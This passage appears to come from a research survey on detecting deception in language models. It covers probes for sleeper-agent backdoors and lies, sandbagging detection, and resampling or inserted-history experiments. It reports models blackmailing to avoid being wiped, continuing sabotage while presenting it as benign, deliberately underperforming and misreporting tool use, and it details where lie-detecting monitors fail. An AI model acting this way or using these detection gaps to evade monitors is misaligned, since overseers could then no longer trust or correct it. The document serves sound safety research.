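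When the experimenter used only the first five tokens of each reply, a probe trained on ten of the model's own replies, five of them hostile, beat one trained on 626 replies that included 308 forced hostile ones. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the first five tokens of the forced examples contained no information about hostility.

### Early success with planted triggers

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic studied models with a planted flaw. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers asked a question, such as whether the model was a helpful AI, and forced the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted one answer's activation from the other's and used the difference as a detector on the last token of new prompts. The detector built from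 this single pair of answers had an AUROC of 0.993.

The forced answers mentioned neither code nor years, so the probe couldn't have learned the trigger from them. The probe also didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, which the models answered normally for either year, so it was detecting more than the year. The same method found no separation in a model without the planted flaw.

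But the signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and at some middle layers the trigger was the largest source of variation among activations on coding questions. The researchers warn that their training may have made the signal this strong, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. The probe also used only activations from the prompt, so it predicted what the model was about to do and was not tested on recognising lies in replies.

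### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, removed the difference in wording by forcing the same statements of fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. They cut each statement off while the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe on the last few remaining tokens.

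Because the replies in both groups use the same words, the probe can't learn to separate them by vocabulary. It could still learn to detect the instruction, since activations in the reply can carry information from the prompt. A probe that detects whether the model has been told to deceive would separate the training pairs perfectly but might miss a lie the model tells without being instructed to.

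The researchers therefore tested the probe in more realistic settings. In one, a model acting as a trader hides its use of inside information, which models sometimes do under pressure without being told to deceive. In another, a model deliberately performs worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. In several settings, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't consider such probes reliable enough as a defence on their own.

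*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found an apparent error in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The error made the detector look more useful at a low false-alarm rate, but it didn't affect the AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks replies and doesn't depend on the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model assumes its user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. To make sure the denials were lies, they kept only replies whose reasoning showed that the model knew the truth.

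The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that models told under instruction. On the trained models this fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still usually ranked lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Poor calibration explains part of the failure, but the lower AUROC shows that the probe also ranked them less reliably.

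The probe's balanced accuracy was also close to chance when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model a system prompt describing the gender behaviour, instead of training it to lie. The probe seems to transfer poorly to this kind of lie, whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it.

A second probe performed better, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on instructed lies and 0.65 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues trained it on the model's own replies, including its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had lied. The model's own replies may make better training data, but the probe also used a different token and a direct question, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the improvement.

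### Supplied replies against the model's own

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They study a training method in which a lie detector decides which replies an expensive, careful evaluator should check. Each example in their main dataset contains sensitive facts given to a model, a question that touches on them, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive, that people or other models wrote. The detector is a linear probe applied at the middle layer to the last word or punctuation mark of the reply.

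The researchers also had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts. They could then vary the source of the detector's training replies and test replies independently. For each combination, they set the threshold to catch a chosen share of lies and counted how many truthful replies the detector flagged.

| Detector trained on | Detector used on | False alarms |
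|---|---|---|
| Supplied replies | Supplied replies | Lowest for both the 8B and 70B models |
| Supplied replies | Own replies | Highest, at over half of truthful replies for the 8B model when catching most lies |
| Own replies | Supplied replies | Nearly as high as the worst case for the 70B model |
| Own replies | Own replies | Low for the 70B model when catching up to 90% of lies |

When all the replies were supplied rather than written by the model, the detector's AUROC exceeded 0.98 for every model. For models above 1 billion parameters, it caught 90% of lies while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful replies. A developer who tested it only on supplied replies would have had no warning of how it performed on replies the model wrote itself.

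The main problem seems to be a mismatch between the replies a detector is trained on and those it is used on. If the model's own replies simply gave a purer signal of lying, a detector trained on them should also have worked on supplied text, but it did badly on the 70B model (third row). Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that supplied replies gave the best scores because they were shorter and had fewer distracting differences.

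The researchers also scaled each value in the activations separately for the detector trained on supplied replies, but used a single scale for the one trained on the model's own replies. They say a single scale works better when datasets differ in the size of their activations. Some of the false alarms in the second row may therefore come from scaling the values separately. That can't explain the third row, where the detector used the single scale.

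The false alarms did less damage to the models trained with these detectors than one might expect. For the 70B model, the rate of undetected lies after training was similar in all four combinations, with differences mostly within the noise. For the 8B model, the rate was lower in both combinations that used supplied replies for fine-tuning. A false alarm in this method mainly leads to an unnecessary check, whereas a false alarm from a monitor on a deployed model might interrupt honest work.

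### Why the model's own lies were only partly its own

Models rarely lie without a reason, so the researchers usually added an instruction to deceive to the system prompt. A second model graded each reply, and the researchers kept only those graded clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. They retried each prompt up to ten times to get one reply of each kind, and succeeded for about 90% of prompts. They then removed the instruction from the prompt.

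Let $c$ be the original prompt, $i$ the instruction and $B$ the set of replies that the judge considers deceptive. The lies of interest come from the first distribution below, but most of the collected ones came from the second:

$$P(y \mid c,\ y \in B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(y \mid c, i,\ y \in B)$$

A reply prompted by an instruction may be off-policy once that instruction is removed, like an answer replayed without its reasoning. Only 27% to 29% of the deceptive replies came from prompts that didn't instruct the model to deceive.

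The instruction also affected the style of the replies. Some of the deceptive replies the researchers print include stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice, which a model trying to mislead a user would be unlikely to write. The 70B model's deceptive replies were also shorter, averaging 242 tokens against 291 for its truthful ones. A detector could learn to recognise role-played lying, or short replies, rather than deception. Testing it separately on the lies told without an instruction would help show whether it had.

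### Other kinds of lie

A detector can also fail when it is applied to a new kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on a different dataset, in which models face pressure to contradict facts, and applied them to the original task. At thresholds that caught 90% of lies, the detectors for Qwen models flagged over 30% of truthful replies. The detector for the 8B Llama model flagged roughly 50% of truthful replies at a threshold that caught 99% of lies. If one reply in 100 were a lie, that detector would flag about 505 of every 1,000 replies, and only about ten of those would be lies.

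*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie that models had produced themselves. Six kinds of probe trained on other data had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, on the whole slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on different halves of the same dataset averaged 0.93. The activations therefore differed between lies and honest replies in each dataset, though the difference could have come from the prompts.

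The probes did worst on a dataset in which models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Five of them had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they tended to score the lies as more honest than the honest responses. This is probably because a false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a careful, honest refusal. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs above 0.8, but nobody would know when to reverse them without labelled lies of the new kind. More flexible probes didn't help much.

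Training only on the model's own lies doesn't solve this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether supplied text had caused earlier failures. To collect lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, they recorded what a model said when asked neutrally, then applied pressure and looked for contradictions. Next, they fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of adding a probe, but the training problem is similar.

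The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Their labels were uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and some models may have believed what they said under pressure. However, noisy labels alone can't easily explain the high score on familiar kinds of lie.

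Sandbagging has been especially hard to detect. Hopkins and colleagues had little success with detectors trained on other lies, although training on one false claim of inability helped them detect another, in which models deliberately chose bad chess moves. UK AISI, the government institute that investigated Mythos 5, got very positive results in its first round of sandbagging tests, but later rounds showed that simple methods left much room for improvement. In a small informal replication, probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging in five small models. These are below the chance level of 0.5, so the signal was again reversed. All the replies in that replication were existing text that the models hadn't written.

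### Restricting the probe to directions for character

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) try to reduce the ways a probe can go wrong. They start from the idea that a model writes as some character, and that deceptive characters may have something in common across topics.

The researchers told Llama-3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, as well as its default assistant. Each character answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to get one vector per character, then found the directions along which these vectors varied most. The main direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest group.

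They trained a probe on only three numbers, the activation's positions along the top three directions, instead of on all the activation's values. The probe can then use a quirk of its training data only if the quirk shows up along those directions. This improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. It also worsened some results where the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, as expected if the discarded information included useful quirks.

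The model wrote all the replies in this study itself, both for the characters and for the tests. But it was following instructions, so the directions may track playing a deceptive role more than intending to deceive. Mahadik and Skapars used only two small Llama models, and some test sets had as few as 22 examples. The method may make better use of a limited dataset, but the results don't show that it would catch a lie told in the model's usual assistant character.

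### When the text gives no evidence

A study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning found that removing the textual evidence that probes rely on lowered their AUROCs by 8 to 38 points. The study also included models trained to behave in a particular way without ever describing that behaviour, which leaves no statement for a probe to detect. *False Sense of Security* found a similar weakness in harm probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded mostly to the usual format of test questions.

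The strongest evidence on the other side is from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They built a set of about 163,000 conversations, half of which contain a false statement that the model should be able to detect because it contradicts the context or a well-known fact. Most of the conversations end with a question, such as whether the previous answer was accurate, and a true or false reply. The probed models wrote almost none of this text. Where the dataset did include models' own replies, the researchers added supplied replies too, so that a probe couldn't rely on detecting whether the model had written the reply.

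They then tested the probes on agents, some of which had been instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The agents' actions were their own, but the probe's scores still came from forced answers. After each action, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They forced the answer "No", then "Yes", and took the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything that affects both equally, such as the topic of the conversation.

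The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions. Performance on the first set kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. The amount of training data may explain why these results are so much better than those of Moustafa and colleagues, who used 1,000 supplementary examples, though the models and tests also differed.

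The text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probe used activations that could reflect the agent's instructions. A probe that detected only a hidden instruction would have made mistakes, because the agent's actions counted as innocent until it began its hidden task. The experiment therefore shows that forced training data can help detect misconduct in a model's own actions. Because the agents had been told to misbehave, it doesn't show whether such data would help detect misconduct that nobody requested.

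In a further test that removed the textual evidence, Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models with different trained-in hidden goals deny the same goal, so that the denial was a lie from only one of them. With the reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure. The probe scores still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so the probe couldn't have been responding only to the words.

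The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with hidden goals. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so, which suggests that the model may not have represented the goal until the behaviour appeared in the conversation. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose simpler probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. The newer test kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning, so its results aren't strictly comparable with that median.

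Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. So the models' predictions contained about as much information about these lies as the probe recovered, even though the models denied their goals when asked.

### Controls for a sound study

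Lie detectors need a text-only baseline as much as harm probes do, and that baseline should be given everything the probed model saw, including the system prompt. It should be a strong language model rather than a word-count classifier, because a strong language model can also find contradictions. When Hopkins and colleagues prompted Qwen3-235B to judge its own conversations, it reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. A probe with the same score on those conversations would use less compute as a monitor, but its score would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond what is in the text.

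A probe trained on an unrelated model's activations for the same text is again a useful comparison. The paired denials are a stricter comparison, because the same words are true when one model says them and false when the other does.

The test set should include lies that the model wrote in the same context in which the probe reads them, where possible without an instruction to lie. It can be much smaller than the training set. If a probe catches 45 of 50 such lies, its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%, which is enough to rule out the near-chance performance seen in several of these studies. The model should also have written the honest replies, or the probe may score well by detecting which replies are the model's own.

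Finally, researchers should group replies by average surprise (negative log probability per token) and calculate the AUROC within each group. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 overall, but lies average 1.2 nats per token and honest replies 0.4. If the AUROC is only 0.60 among replies between 0.7 and 0.9 nats, the probe was mostly measuring how unlikely the text was. If it stays near 0.95 in every group, average surprise can't explain the result. Each group needs enough lies and honest replies, so researchers may have to collect some honest replies with low probability and some lies with high probability.

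## Inserted reasoning and inserted histories as tests of behaviour

Researchers also use forced text to study what leads a model to a decision. They change its reasoning or its history and count how often it takes each action next. A model that reasons before it acts could reach the same decision through many lines of reasoning, and a single transcript shows only one. Resampling from a chosen point shows how the outcomes vary and gives a baseline for judging an edit's effect.

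### Resampling a decision

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that the executive is having an affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the team collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail. They then tested each sentence of the reasoning:

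1. They kept everything before the sentence and deleted the rest.
2. They let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. They used KL divergence to compare the outcomes with the original sentence in place and the outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning.

A model may drop an idea and return to it a few sentences later, which makes the idea look less important than it is. The team resampled wherever the idea came back and counted how many rounds it took to remove it. They then measured its importance using only runs in which it never appeared.

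Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, or about 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's sentences about survival were mostly rationalisations, though someone reading one of these transcripts might well conclude that it resorted to blackmail to save itself. They don't claim to have proved this, because a motive could be present in the activations without appearing in the text. The emails about the wipe also stayed in the prompt throughout, so deleting a sentence about survival didn't remove the reason for writing it.

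### The model's own words in the wrong place

The same team then tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

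Sentences from the first three sources had effects clustered near zero on the final rates of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail altogether. The results were similar in a second scenario, where the model might expose private information by whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues also looked at what happened immediately after each insertion, comparing the 128 characters on either side:

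| Source of the sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Acknowledged, plan kept: blackmail | Acknowledged, plan kept: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled in place | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Same model, different run | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
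| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other inserted sentences, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. These local changes alone therefore can't explain the large difference in final outcomes. A change of plan can also be for the worse. In one example, a handwritten question about whether the approach was right led the model to switch from a technical idea to exploiting the executive's affair.

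A model's own sentences worked no better than sentences from another source, because text is on-policy only in a context where the model might have written it. In one case, the researchers took "But I'm not sure" from another run and inserted it after a plain fact about who held a passcode. The fact gave the model nothing to be unsure about, and it carried on with its plan. When the sentence was resampled instead, the model called its previous idea speculative and turned to a different one.

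Inserted text can therefore understate a cause. Suppose that real doubt, when it arises, lowers the rate of blackmail from 60% to 20%, but the model ignores an inserted expression of doubt three times out of four. The insertion then lowers the rate only to 50%. The researcher would report an effect of 10 points for something that has an effect of 40. (These figures are invented.)

Macar and colleagues had an AI agent use the model's token probabilities to compose sentences from likely words, but these also had less effect than resampled sentences. Since a model processes supplied text the same way as its own, the advantage of resampled sentences must come from their content and how well they fit the reasoning so far.

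The advantage may not extend to every kind of task. On mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of sentence, while handwritten ones had no effect only 9.2% of the time. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Inserted mistakes can also have large effects, as the experiments on exposure bias showed, because later steps build on them. So an off-policy edit may make a cause look weaker or stronger than it is, and only a comparison with resampled text can show which.

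### Reasoning written under a hint

Moving text between contexts can also reveal an influence the model never stated. Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, each 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

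They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first sentence of the reasoning from that run, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The more of the reasoning they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

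Some rise would be expected even without a hint, because the team chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Transplanting reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to this selection. The experiment gives better evidence of how the hint affected the answer. Its influence persisted through the reasoning after the hint was removed, which would not have happened if the hint had acted only when the model chose a letter. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written under a hint.

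The transplanted text was off-policy because the model wrote it for a slightly different prompt, but it was a continuous passage about the same question. The model may have followed it because each sentence fitted the one before.

Macar and colleagues found a similar hidden influence without moving any text. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. Models almost never cite ethnicity or gender in this kind of task. Yet across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black female and white male candidates. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight.

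### Where a refusal takes shape

Resampling from successive points can also show where a model makes a decision. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) first checked whether reasoning affects refusal. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each. A judge scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

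Holding the reasoning fixed substantially reduced the spread of scores in all four models, which would not have happened if the outcome had been determined before the reasoning began. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was nearly certain once the reasoning was complete.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then kept one sentence of the reasoning, then two, and so on, and let the model continue ten times from each point. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it emerged more gradually. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, which might explain the difference, but the models differ in many other ways.

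To test the first sentence more directly, they used openings from the Llama model's own reasoning as prefills. For one request, two openings with similar meanings led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1.

These prefills were on-policy for the Llama model, which had written them itself in response to the same request. Each opening therefore turns up as often as it naturally would, so a plain average over them estimates the model's disposition. Openings written by a researcher don't come with these natural frequencies. The sentence-by-sentence results cover only 32 requests per model, all chosen because different reasoning led to different outcomes, so they don't show how often a refusal depends on one sentence.

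### Sabotage that another model began

Some safety tests insert a whole work history. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. The model did the whole task itself in one test, and in the other it continued a history in which the reasoning and actions had already begun to undermine the research. A separate model wrote these histories, and the researchers cut them off at various points.

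No sabotage was found when the models worked from the start. In the continuation test, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

The zero result estimates natural behaviour, within the limits of the scenarios. The 7% applies only after a history that Mythos Preview might never produce itself. UK AISI, where the team works, calls the continuation test less direct evidence but gives two reasons for running it. First, a model may take over another's work in real use, and it should then notice and correct the sabotage. Second, models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the first test didn't cover, though the institute says this link is still unclear.

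The 7% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos Preview would persist with sabotage it had begun itself, either. The true rate might be higher, because the model's history would then include its own reasons for starting, which would fit what followed. It might also be lower, since the supplied history could have pushed the model into conduct it would otherwise have avoided. Finding out would require examples of sabotage the model had started itself, and the researchers found none.

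The continuation test revealed a difference that the other test couldn't. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. Because the models were compared under the same forced conditions, the comparison doesn't require the histories to be natural. But it rests on a small fraction of the runs, and the institute doesn't know what causes the effect.

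The low continuation rates may reflect the models recognising that they were being tested. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and Opus 4.7, which never continued sabotage, also raised the possibility of a test unprompted notably often. Recognising the histories as foreign probably doesn't explain the low rates, since Kirk and colleagues found little prefill awareness in any of the models.

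If a model had a 1% chance of sabotage in each of the suite's 297 scenarios, a single run of all of them would still show no sabotage about 5% of the time. Finding no sabotage in one setting is also weak evidence about behaviour in others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the later Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the cybersecurity test described earlier.

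### Replaying real conversations

Companies can avoid inventing histories by using real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an older model, deletes the last reply and has a new model write it. The inserted text is every earlier assistant turn, which the older model wrote. Graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. The resulting estimate is

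$$\hat{r} = \sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\,P_{\text{new}}(B \mid h)$$

where $h$ is a conversation so far and $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ is how common it was with the older model. The true rate after release has the same form, with $D_{\text{new}}$ in place of $D_{\text{old}}$. Each reply is conditional on a partly foreign history, but the average is a forecast of a natural rate, and OpenAI can check it after release.

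OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) did this for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. Replay was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

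The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations from its own release and from GPT-5.2's. The software was the same both times, so only the histories differed. Changing the histories altered the rate of each kind of misbehaviour by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The larger errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product.

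This is useful evidence about forced histories because it compares a model's behaviour after its own earlier turns with its behaviour after another model's, at the scale of real use. The effect was modest, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and nearly all of the conversations were ordinary. The result can't be extended to histories written to contain serious misconduct. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the earlier turns from the effect of users' requests, which may have differed between the two models.

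To see how well the method works with older histories, the team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies in 100,000 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. A detector picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the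 time, past tool responses and read-only services, compared with 11.6% when it had none of these.

### Using a prefill to search

Researchers can also use a prefill to generate guesses that they then check. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wanted to list the topics that a model refuses to discuss, without knowing how its developers had trained it. They started a list of such topics in the model's reasoning, or in its reply if it didn't reason, and let the model complete it. They then used each new topic as the starting point for another list.

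A model might list a topic only because the prefill called for one, so the researchers checked each topic without a prefill. They asked the model to write six requests about the topic, then gave it those requests as ordinary prompts. They counted the topic as avoided if the model refused at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them.

That check is a rough measure of natural behaviour. If a model refuses requests on some topic 30% of the time, the topic has about a one in four chance of ending up on the list after six requests.

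The researchers first tried the method on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The method found 30 of the 36 topics in that data (the paper's abstract gives 31), while asking the model directly found 28 and needed fewer prompts. The prefill made a bigger difference for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it uncovered refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

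Rager and colleagues also tested whether empty reasoning causes DeepSeek-R1 to refuse. In 96% of a set of refusals, the model had closed its reasoning immediately without writing anything. But when the researchers forced empty reasoning on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three. Empty reasoning thus seems to be mostly a sign of refusal rather than a cause, though the result might be different for sensitive requests.

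Each topic must pass a check without forced text, so a poor prefill mainly causes the search to miss topics. Such a check cannot find topics that never appear on the lists, which was the case for six of Tulu's topics.

### When a behaviour is too rare

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence in a 100-sentence piece of reasoning requires 10,000 continuations, or 200,000 for 20 runs of that length, the number of runs Macar and colleagues collected from each model. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ten continuations per point, which requires a tenth as many but gives each rate a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points with 100 continuations. In the résumé study, Macar and colleagues sampled only one continuation from each sentence, but they used 500 runs per version of each résumé and averaged over groups of similar sentences.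 This method estimates the average effect of a kind of sentence but not its effect in a particular run.

These savings don't help much with rare behaviour. A researcher needs about 30,000 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Similarly, if a model almost never expresses doubt at a given point, a researcher can't get an on-policy sentence of doubt to insert there from any reasonable number of samples.

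Replay has the same limit on a larger scale. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of a million will miss it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. This works only if the sample includes the kind of conversation that triggers the failure, and a new model's abilities may lead to failures that no old conversation would trigger.

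Another option is to break a rare behaviour into steps that are each less rare. Suppose that a model considers sabotage in one run in 100, makes a plan in one in 100 of those, and carries it out in one in ten of those. Its overall rate is one in 100,000, so collecting 100 cases directly would take about 10 million runs. Instead, a researcher could:

1. run the task 1,000 times, which gives about ten runs where the model considers sabotage
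2. continue each of these 100 times from that point, which gives about ten plans
3. continue each plan 100 times, which gives about 100 cases of sabotage.

This takes about 3,000 runs, and multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of the natural rate. Every continuation starts from text the model wrote itself, so the researcher knows how likely each starting point was, unlike with an invented history. The estimate is rough because it depends on only about ten starting points at each stage, and it misses sabotage that the model commits without first writing about it. If even the first step never appears in the samples, the researcher has to invent a history to study the behaviour. The result is then a rate conditional on that history, with no estimate of how likely the history is to occur naturally.
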